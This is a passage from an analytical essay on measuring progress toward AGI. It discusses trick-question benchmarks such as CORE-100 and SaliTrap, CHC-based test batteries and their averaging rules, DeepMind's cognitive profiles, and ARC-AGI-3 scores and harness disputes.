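A developer can fix a model's answer to one famous question without fixing the weakness behind it, so tests that cover many questions of the same type are more useful. Li and colleagues wrote 142 prompts in which an unstated requirement rules out the tempting answer, and 14 models got 84% right on average. When the requirement was that some object had to be present, as in the car wash question, the models averaged 61.5% and GPT-5.4 got 60.6%. This is good evidence that the car wash error belongs to a class of failures that persisted in capable models in early 2026.

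The same researchers then built CORE-100, a set of 100 paired scenarios that differ by a small edit. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces an object too heavy to carry with one a person can carry, which changes the sensible action. Five people judged each version. All ten models made more mistakes when the requirement was absent than when it applied, so the usual tests, which include only cases where it applies, made every model look better than it was.

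*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) introduced SaliTrap, a test of 1,145 requests that rest on an impossibility hidden among numbers, such as plans to carry water in a slotted spoon or to light a lighter 50 metres under water. A model passes only if it identifies the impossibility and does not go on to produce a plan. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the items, and GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%.

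| | CORE-100, requirement applies | CORE-100, requirement removed | SaliTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 88% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% | 41.2% |
| Human raters | 96% | 90% | – |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did best on CORE-100 but third worst on SaliTrap, although both tests are supposed to measure attention to unstated requirements. One reason may be that CORE-100 offers two labelled choices, one of which is sensible, while SaliTrap requires the model to object to a request without being prompted to question it. Another may be selection, since Wu and colleagues revised their items until a strong model failed them. They say their test is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use.

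A tendency to comply with requests also seems to contribute to these failures. In 44% of the items, GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem and then carried out the request anyway. When Wu and colleagues took failures of this kind and asked about the relevant fact on its own, the models could often supply it. Such a model has the common sense knowledge but still doesn't give the user a workable plan. Claude Opus 4.7 raised no objection in 31% of the items, much like the older models that Golsefid found calculating from impossible premises.

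### More thinking and better tools

Some failures become less common when a model has longer to reason. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) tested eight models on 100 trick questions in 20 categories. One question asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the troubleshooting steps or phone the provider. Extra reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%, the best score of any model in English.

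Changes in individual categories were much larger than the average change, and they went in both directions. Opus gained 33 points on questions about what a speaker really means, while GPT-5.4 lost 27 on simple physics. These figures are based on very few answers. Tang describes ten runs per question but gives a total of 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs per question. With five questions in a category, the loss in physics would then be four answers out of fifteen. The modest overall gain is therefore better evidence than the changes in individual categories, and it suggests that more thinking time is not a general solution.

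Tools help a model with difficult calculations, but they help much less when it has misunderstood the problem, because a program can run correctly and still solve the wrong problem. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found no gain in robustness from letting a model run code on versions of the GSM-Symbolic problems. A method in which the model turns each problem into a program was the least robust of those tested.

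Another proposed fix is better prompts. Wu and colleagues report that added instructions alone closed much of the gap on their test, SaliTrap. However, every item in SaliTrap contains an impossibility, so a model that treated every question as suspect would also score better. Results from Li and colleagues support this concern. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on their questions with hidden requirements by nine points, but did not make the model any better at telling the paired scenarios of CORE-100 apart. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model they tested improved on that measure.

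### Letters, clocks and a chess app

Language models became known for miscounting the letters in words, which they receive as fragments rather than separate letters. A short program counts letters perfectly, so a model that uses a code tool should not make this mistake. The leading models may no longer need that help. Several of Golikov and colleagues' alterations required models to rearrange individual letters, yet GPT-5.4 lost only 3% of its accuracy on average. Some open-weight models' accuracy fell to zero on the tasks that broke words into letters, so the weakness persists outside the leading models. This evidence is indirect, because unscrambling text is not quite the same task as counting letters.

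In early 2025, *Lost in Time* (2025) tested easy pictures of clocks on seven models that accept images. All seven misread 2:00, 4:00 and 5:00, though only one misread 12:00. A few months later, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) reported progress in GPT-4.1 in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, but doubted that it had learned to read clocks in general rather than just the patterns in its training images. These results are too old to show whether leading models still fail.

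Drawing clocks is a separate skill, and the evidence on it is much more recent. *It's Always 10:10* (October 2026) reported a test of 20 current image generators. Its title refers to the position in which many of them put the hands, whatever time the user requests. Each model produced nine images with three clocks apiece. When the request gave the times in digits, three models got all nine images right and 11 got none completely right. An example image helped a great deal, and two models went from none right to all nine.

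The last example combines a hard task with an easy one. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to write a web app for practising three chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models could code a board with draggable pieces, but the positions they set up were often invalid. In one, Black was already in check although it was White's turn. A beginner might struggle with the programming but would check that the puzzles worked. Mineault and colleagues warned that developers might fix this example before anyone read about it. The models tested date from late 2025, so the example is weak evidence about current models.

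### From a silly mistake to "not general"

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes how some people took the car wash answers spreading online as confirmation that AI isn't very intelligent. Supporting that conclusion requires evidence of how people answer the same questions, which most of the tests lack. Tang, for instance, calls his questions trivially easy for humans but has no formal human baseline. Wunderlich got one through the polling firm Rapidata, which asked 10,000 people the car wash question. Only 71.5% chose driving, about the same as GPT-5's seven out of ten. The other 2,850 people's answers don't show that they lack general intelligence. Many presumably answered quickly, without much thought.

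Careful readers do better. The raters for CORE-100 chose the sensible action more than 90% of the time across both versions. This figure somewhat overstates people's ability, because the raters were trained volunteers and Li and colleagues kept only the scenarios on which at least four out of five agreed. A fair comparison would match a hurried person with a model that answers at once, and a careful person with a model that has time to reason. On CORE-100, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as the raters at telling the paired scenarios apart, and the other nine models were worse.

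Selection makes the failures look more common than they are. The car wash question became famous because four assistants got it wrong, and people don't share the thousands of ordinary questions that the same assistants answer well. Researchers could build a test on which people also did badly by keeping only questions that had fooled a clever person. So Claude Opus 4.7's score of 54.8% on SaliTrap doesn't mean that it gets nearly half of everyday questions wrong. Under the strict standard, however, any lasting shortfall counts, and selected questions can still reveal one if people do well on them. Because CORE-100 has human raters, it is better evidence against generality than the larger and more dramatic SaliTrap.

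Hassabis's comparison with experts, who rarely fail the easier problems in their own field, is a good answer to the point about human error. A system with an olympiad medal should be compared with experts rather than a crowd of hurried strangers, and it is hard to imagine a gold medallist regularly subtracting the small apples. People who have mastered hard problems have almost always mastered the easy ones, so an examiner need not test both. The older results show that the same is not true of models.

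For the best models of 2026, though, the argument is weakest in mathematics, the field that Hassabis chose, because rewording lowers their scores so little there. It is stronger for practical everyday reasoning, in which nearly every adult is an expert. GPT-5.4 fails about two in five questions where an object has to be present, across many scenarios, and does clearly worse than the raters on the paired questions. By the strict standard, these results are enough to say that GPT-5.4 is not AGI.

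The same argument is much weaker against DeepSeek V4 Pro, at least on CORE-100. The newest language models in these studies are from the generation of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and later ones may do much better. GPT-4o scored 39.7% on Tang's trick questions, and GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%.

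## Test batteries modelled on human cognition

To measure how much of human ability a system covers, testers need a list of the abilities people have and a separate test for each. Trick questions can expose weaknesses, but they don't measure this coverage. Psychologists have worked on lists of human abilities for over a century, and two groups of AI researchers have recently adapted them for machines.

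### How psychologists arrived at a list

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many populations and cultures, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). A single overall score typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's results on a set of tests. Results on some tests also correlate more strongly with each other than with the rest, and psychologists take each cluster of these tests as a sign of a narrower ability.

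Suppose several hundred people take four tests: vocabulary, general facts, rotating shapes in the head and folding paper in the head. The two verbal tests have a correlation of 0.7, as do the two spatial tests, but each verbal test has a correlation of only 0.4 with each spatial test. (Zero would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one.) A statistician then looks for the combination of scores that captures the most variation, which here is the total, at 62.5%. The next best is the difference between verbal and spatial scores, which captures another 22.5%. The statistician would infer one general ability and two narrower ones without having observed any of them directly.

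Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, is the result of many analyses of this kind. In its hierarchy, general intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge are in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as linking a name to a face, are at the bottom. *A Definition of AGI* reports that almost all the major clinical intelligence tests had moved towards this scheme by the 2000s.

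CHC is better supported as a description of test scores than as an account of the mind. Krakauer distinguishes the well-established statistical pattern, that scores on different tests correlate, from the idea that a single mental capacity causes it. Scores could also correlate because every test draws on an overlapping mix of small processes, or because abilities help one another develop.

### Ten domains and a total

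In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and 32 co-authors turned CHC into a test for AI systems. They divided cognition into ten domains, each worth 10% of a total called the AGI Score. A system that scores 100% would count as AGI by their definition, which uses a well-educated adult as the standard. The table shows the results from *A Definition of AGI* as percentages of the marks available in each domain.

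| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | Find the constant that makes an integral equal 1 | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Fit three cities and a meeting into a 14-day trip | 0 | 70 |
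| Working memory | Pick out the nonsense words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user gave earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat pattern that cannot fold into a cube | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 60 |
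| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 30 | 30 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points from one model to the other. A third of that came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored nothing because it couldn't process images or sound. Scores for long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval and speed did not improve. In retrieval, both models produced ideas fluently but got no marks for avoiding invented facts. One question tests for this by asking about Napoleon's key strategy in a South African campaign that never took place.

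The ten domains contain 47 smaller tests, each marked separately. GPT-5 got full marks on 21, partial marks on eight and zero on 18, including tests of working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, reasoning about shapes, and keeping a musical beat.

GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage is its most serious result under the strict standard. The tests in this domain require a system to use information it encountered hours or days earlier, such as a person's name, the ending of a user's draft novel or a new balance sheet format. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the deficit to amnesia. They regard putting old material back into the context window, as developers can do, as a workaround rather than a form of memory. The result fits Hassabis's complaint about frozen models, and it would also count against GPT-5 on Legg's lower standard, since a typical adult remembers much of the previous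 day.

GPT-5's full marks for planning are much less informative. Planning is worth only 1% of the total, and the example task, the 14-day trip, is a puzzle whose constraints are all stated in the question. Hassabis's student, who chooses a degree to prepare for a job ten years away, has to plan with changing goals and missing information.

The scheme specifies tasks but has no fixed set of questions. Graders mark the answers by hand and can use the best tests available at the time, so a company cannot raise its score simply by training on a published list. But Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders could arrive at different totals. Burnell and colleagues object that earlier schemes, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

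Many well-educated adults would probably score below 100%, since the sample questions cover calculus, Iran's Guardian Council and the poses of ancient sculpture. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a full score represents someone who has mastered all the tested areas, not just someone with a college degree. In practice, their standard is higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, though still far below the best that any human has done.

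In August 2026, the project page for *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 model using the same method. The 57% score dates from 2025, and some of the weaknesses may have shrunk or disappeared since then.

### Choosing an average

GPT-5's ten scores add up to 570, so their ordinary average is 57. This average lets a strength make up for a weakness, since ten extra points in mathematics raise it as much as ten in memory. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the scores' product, does not allow this. GPT-5's lowest score is 0, which makes the product and therefore the geometric mean 0 as well.

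Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the difficulty. They note that a system with a total of 90% but nothing for memory storage would be severely limited, and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a different kind of total that penalises uneven scores. It uses a family of averages,

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*),

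where *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more strongly. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. Fourati takes the average of *M*(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, so the result does not rest on one choice of strictness.

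By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. Fourati used figures in which GPT-5's ordinary average was 58%. With the scores in the table above, GPT-5 gets about 23% by his measure. The next table applies each rule to those scores and to three invented profiles. Its second row follows a simulation in which Fourati raised only the memory storage score.

| Profile | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Lowest score | Fourati's measure |
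|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-5 with 30 for memory storage | 60 | 54 | 30 | 54 |
| 100 in nine domains, 0 for memory storage | 90 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| 57 in every domain | 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 |

The third row is the forgetful system that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about. Its ordinary average of 90 makes it look nearly finished, but Fourati's measure gives it 38 because it cannot learn anything lasting. The measure also distinguishes GPT-5 from a system with the same ordinary average but even scores across abilities.

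But the measure is very sensitive to scores close to zero. The formula is undefined when a score is zero and *p* is negative, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. His geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16% instead of 0 only because of this substitution. The exact number matters less for his final measure, as long as it is tiny. But if GPT-5's score for memory storage increased from zero to just 1%, the measure would rise from about 23 to about 36, making a small improvement look like a large one.

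The result also depends on how finely testers divide the abilities. When Fourati used geometric means within the domains, GPT-5's hearing score fell from 60% to almost nothing because the model got no marks for rhythm, music or the sounds within words, though it got full marks for transcribing speech. Fourati concludes that even 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. The drop may equally show that such a strict rule stops being useful when there are many small tests, since almost any system will fail one of them.

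Fourati offers some outside support for the 24% figure. GPT-5 scored 10–18% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because the two percentages measure different things. Harder puzzles would have seemed to support a lower measure, and easier ones would have seemed to support the ordinary average.

The choice of weights affects the score less than the choice of averaging rule. Hendrycks and colleagues say that equal weights are one reasonable option among many. Counting memory storage twice would lower GPT-5's ordinary average from 57 to 52, while leaving out speed would raise it to 60. Weighting each of the 47 small tests equally would produce 54. Different averaging rules give GPT-5 scores from 0 to 57.

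All these rules give 100% only if a system has full marks in every domain, so they set the same threshold for AGI but give different measures of how far away a system is. The lowest score is the natural test for the strict standard, since one lasting shortfall is enough to fail. But it measures progress poorly, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get zero. The ten separate scores are more useful than any of the totals for seeing what has improved and what is missing.

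### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 produces a cognitive profile, with a separate score for each mental ability and no overall total. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but they recommend measuring it alongside the faculties.

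In the first of three testing stages, researchers give the system many tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one ability as far as possible. The tasks should be held out, meaning kept private so that no model can train on them, and an independent group should check both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people and others very hard. They should also come in several formats, since format alone can change a score. This may partly explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro did so much better on CORE-100 than on SaliTrap.

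In the second stage, people do the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They set this minimum because many real tasks need knowledge that people acquire at school and develop later.

In the third stage, researchers work out what percentage of the sample the system beats in each faculty. This can differ widely from the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Suppose people average 46 out of 50 on an easy test, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and their scores follow a bell curve. A system that scores 43 gets 86% of the answers right but beats only about 2% of people. If the average on a hard test is 8, with a standard deviation of 4, a system that scores 16 gets only 32% right but beats about 98% of people. Percentiles are therefore good at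 revealing a jagged system, because a system that fails at something nearly everyone can do will rank near the bottom in that faculty.

Averaging can still hide weaknesses within a faculty. To give one percentile for executive functions, researchers must combine planning with other abilities, such as resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking. A system that could hardly plan might still reach the human median if it did very well on the rest. Burnell and colleagues mention simple averaging and a more complex method that also estimates each question's difficulty, but they do not choose between them. Anyone using a profile to judge whether a system meets the strict standard would also need to see the results for the individual abilities within each faculty.

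Burnell and colleagues published profiles of three hypothetical systems. They had no profiles of real systems to show because several faculties still lacked good tests, and many existing tests were public and so open to contamination. When they released the framework, Google announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes to fill the gaps. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition.

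Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026) describes one of the four grand-prize winners, a test of metacognition called GAUGE. It measures how well a model judges its own confidence and whether it declines to answer when unsure. The researchers tried it on eight models, using questions from mathematics, logic and general knowledge. GAUGE is useful for testing one faculty, but nobody appears to have since profiled a real system across all ten faculties.

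Such a profile would have been useful in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, that no test of AGI is generally accepted, and that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the abilities researchers have proposed. Strong results on mathematics and computer tasks are good evidence about those abilities, but they don't show how Astra compares with people in attention, social understanding or lasting memory. They are therefore not enough to establish Huang's claim under the strict standard.

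### Whether human categories fit machines

A short test can measure a broad ability only if success on it predicts success on many other tasks. Psychologists have checked that people who remember a list of words well usually remember other things well too, so a tester doesn't need to test everything. The same inference is riskier for a machine. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage, a combination that almost no person could have, because people learn mathematics by remembering what they have studied.

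Krakauer looked for the human pattern in AI systems by treating language models like people taking a set of tests. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Among the 19 models with complete results on five of the benchmarks, a single factor explained 90% of the variation in scores, compared with the 40–60% typical of people.

These results do not show that models have more general intelligence than people. All five benchmarks are written tests of knowledge, mathematics or programming. The models also come from different years, and later ones are better at nearly everything. Similarly, height and vocabulary are correlated among children because both increase with age. Krakauer notes this problem and adds that models learn from much the same text and that companies work to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks. He also cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which covered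 591 models and found a lower figure of about 66%.

Krakauer also argues that models' abilities have begun to vary more independently. On four benchmarks, the main factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The later group contains only four models, so their scores can have at most three independent patterns, and the largest must explain at least a third of the variation however weakly the abilities are related. Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm a second factor, and the apparent change could easily be chance.

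A deeper problem with relying on correlations is that they come from differences between test-takers, so they cannot reveal a weakness that every model shares. If all 39 models had scored zero for memory storage, the analysis could not have detected it. An ability that practically every adult has to the same degree also contributes little to the correlations behind CHC, so the theory may leave out some of what people have in common.

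Common sense is a likely example. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 full marks for it, and their sample questions include whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Yet GPT-5 sometimes told people who wanted to wash their cars to walk to the car wash, and the later GPT-5.4 still failed many similar questions. People who design tests for adults have little reason to write difficult questions about things all adults know, but a battery for machines needs them. DeepMind's list of faculties is less prone to this problem because its sources include laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as test scores.

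The strict standard requires every ability humans have, so a list of human abilities is the right place to start, however differently a machine works from a brain. Critics could still argue that human categories are the wrong ones for machines. Burnell and colleagues accept that some parts of human cognition may turn out to be irrelevant to AI systems, which already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers, but they judge a system by what it can do and not by how it does it. Machines do need more testing than people, because testers cannot assume that a machine which passes one task will pass similar ones.

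### The missing top of the scale

Neither battery tests invention at the level Hassabis requires. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately limit theirs to abilities that well-educated people often have. Its fluency tests come closest to measuring creativity. In these, the test-taker lists uses for a pencil, suggests ways to get a reluctant child to school, or draws a path across a grid in different ways. GPT-5 earned four of the six marks for them. Producing ideas quickly may help an inventor, but a long list of uses for a pencil is very weak evidence that someone could produce a new physical theory.

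Burnell and colleagues leave creativity off their list partly because quality is difficult to judge. They also suggest that novelty and quality may be features of intelligent behaviour in general, in which case creativity is not a separate faculty that a test could isolate.

They may well be right that creativity is not a separate faculty, but Hassabis's requirement stands either way because it concerns how much a system achieves. Einstein may have used the same faculties as any other physicist and used them far better. Comparing a system with a sample of ordinary adults cannot measure a difference that large. The tasks in both batteries, like olympiad problems, also give the system a question that has already been chosen.

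## Unfamiliar games and puzzles

A test score shows how well a system does a task, but not how much practice or prior knowledge it needed. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that this missing information matters most, and proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Suppose two people play a new card game equally well, but one has played 20 rounds and the other 20,000. The first person's result is much stronger evidence that they can learn the next game. Already knowing a similar game could also improve someone's play without showing an ability to learn. The problem is worse with machines, because developers can give them millions of practice rounds.

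Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests built on this idea. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This is about as broad as Hassabis's definition, but it is about learning skills rather than already having them. A system with every ability on Hassabis's list would therefore fail if each had taken a thousand lifetimes of practice, and one that knew no physics could qualify if it learned the subject as quickly as a good student.

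### From grids to games

Chollet published the first test, ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, the rule might make loose shapes drop as if pulled by gravity. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so remembering old answers should not help. The rules draw only on ideas that almost everyone has, such as simple geometry and the fact that objects persist.

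Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, made the first real progress. The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. People need an average of about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for the original. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

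Practice may explain part of those scores. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the numbers 3 and 6 to green and magenta, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned the benchmark. The format was evidently in the model's training data, but this doesn't show that the private test questions were.

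Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million weights, trained solely on ARC data, that solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test tasks. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one graphics chip. The model solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2 and could not hold a conversation or do anything else. Chollet warned about high scores like this one, which come from specialised practice.

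ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and the player can use a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning and plan how to do it. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols.

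Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practising on the public ones should be of limited use. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 of those 110. It calls this set semi-private because the models run on their makers' servers, which creates a small risk of a leak.

### One game and its score

In the public game cd82, the screen shows a container and, in the top left corner, a target picture. One key rotates the container and another applies paint. To match the target, the player has to turn the container the right way and then apply the paint. A newcomer has to discover what the keys do, realise that the picture is the goal, and work out how to use the keys to reproduce it.

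The score depends on how many actions this takes. For each completed level it is

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²,

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the system used. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, but this cannot make up for unfinished levels. Later levels count for more, since they usually require a real understanding of the game, while a player can sometimes finish the first by luck.

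In this invented example, a system completes three levels out of five:

| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1/15 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2/15 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 56% | 3/15 |
| 4 | 40 | Not completed | 0% | 4/15 |
| 5 | 50 | Not reached | 0% | 5/15 |

Its score for the game is 21%. If it had matched the baseline on all three completed levels, it would have scored 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

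*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that restarting a level also counts as an action. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that neither reasoning time nor any program the system runs on its own side affects the score. A system could therefore try a thousand moves in its own simulation, and only the one it makes in the game would count. The score measures how much experience of the game a system needs rather than how much computing it uses.

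To set the baseline, the foundation paid members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two completed every level. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The April revision of the foundation's paper uses a more lenient baseline, the middle performer among those who completed the level, such as the third of five.

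ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game solved it, and for many games six or more did. It doesn't mean that an average person would score 100%. Alberto claims in the newsletter commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score over 90%, but OpenAI used the foundation's play logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in the comparison, but its estimate is consistent with how the foundation chose the games and the baseline. A system that scores 50% may therefore be close to an ordinary first-time player.

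### How the early models failed

The best models of early 2026 were far below that level. The highest score in the April paper was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 records of these two models playing, along with their written reasoning. Coding agents compared the models' play in the public games with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

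The most common failure was to notice what an action did without seeing what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth action which key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen the paint applied. It never combined these observations into a plan to rotate the container before painting, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, the arcade game with a bat and a ball, and the models likened other games to Tetris, Pong or Frogger. They then wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply, so prior knowledge, which usually raises a test score, lowered it here.

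Sometimes a model won a level despite misunderstanding how the game worked. In ka59, a game with two characters and two targets, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. The mistake didn't matter on that level, but the second level required the player to match shapes and push things. Opus kept clicking on the targets to fill them, never recovered, and scored 2.04% for the game.

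Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory and stick to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but then move on to others without acting on it. ARC Prize had to use a special mode to get GPT-5.5 to describe its reasoning, so those records are a less direct guide to how it played in the scored runs. The test software may also have contributed to its indecision. OpenAI later found that the official setup discarded its models' private reasoning after every action, which would make it hard for any player to stay with a plan.

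### Two scores for one model

Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July 2026. ARC Prize scored Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on 24 July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions. On the same day, ARC Prize published a second score of 99.9% for Astra, using a different harness.

The standard harness gives every model the same plain interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses memory features made by the model's own developer. It preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and summarises the older parts of a long game to save space. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on the semi-private games for each setting of how much the model reasons:

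| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better using the adapter with no extra reasoning than using the standard harness with the most reasoning. How the system keeps track of the game therefore seems to matter more than how long it reasons about each move. The adapter's best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the standard harness.

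The ARC Prize Foundation had good reasons to start with a plain setup. A harness can contain a lot of its designers' intelligence. To demonstrate this, the foundation built the "Human Intelligence Harness" with as much human help as possible, and it scores 95.3% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Such help may not transfer to other games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that results from specially engineered harnesses are not a useful measure of progress towards AGI, and points out that people solve the games without tools or advice.

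OpenAI objected that the plain setup handicapped its models. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness deleted the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see at most 42 past screens. The harness also discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

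Chollet largely accepted this. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. But he allowed general settings available to every customer, provided testers report them and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

Chollet's distinction is sensible. When a harness contains a strategy for the games, the results reflect the work of its designers. Letting a model remember its own reasoning only gives it something that every human player already has. A person who forgot each thought after every move, and had only brief notes, would probably do much worse too. The adapter's conditions are therefore arguably closer to the human players' than the standard conditions are. This argument doesn't extend to every harness. In another test, Astra could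 write and run programs, and it built its own maze solver for one game, whereas the human players did not even have a scratch pad.

Testing the whole system also has practical advantages. Burnell and colleagues argue that it will become increasingly hard to separate a model from its other components, since companies often keep the inner workings secret. They add that the human brain also has distinct parts with different functions.

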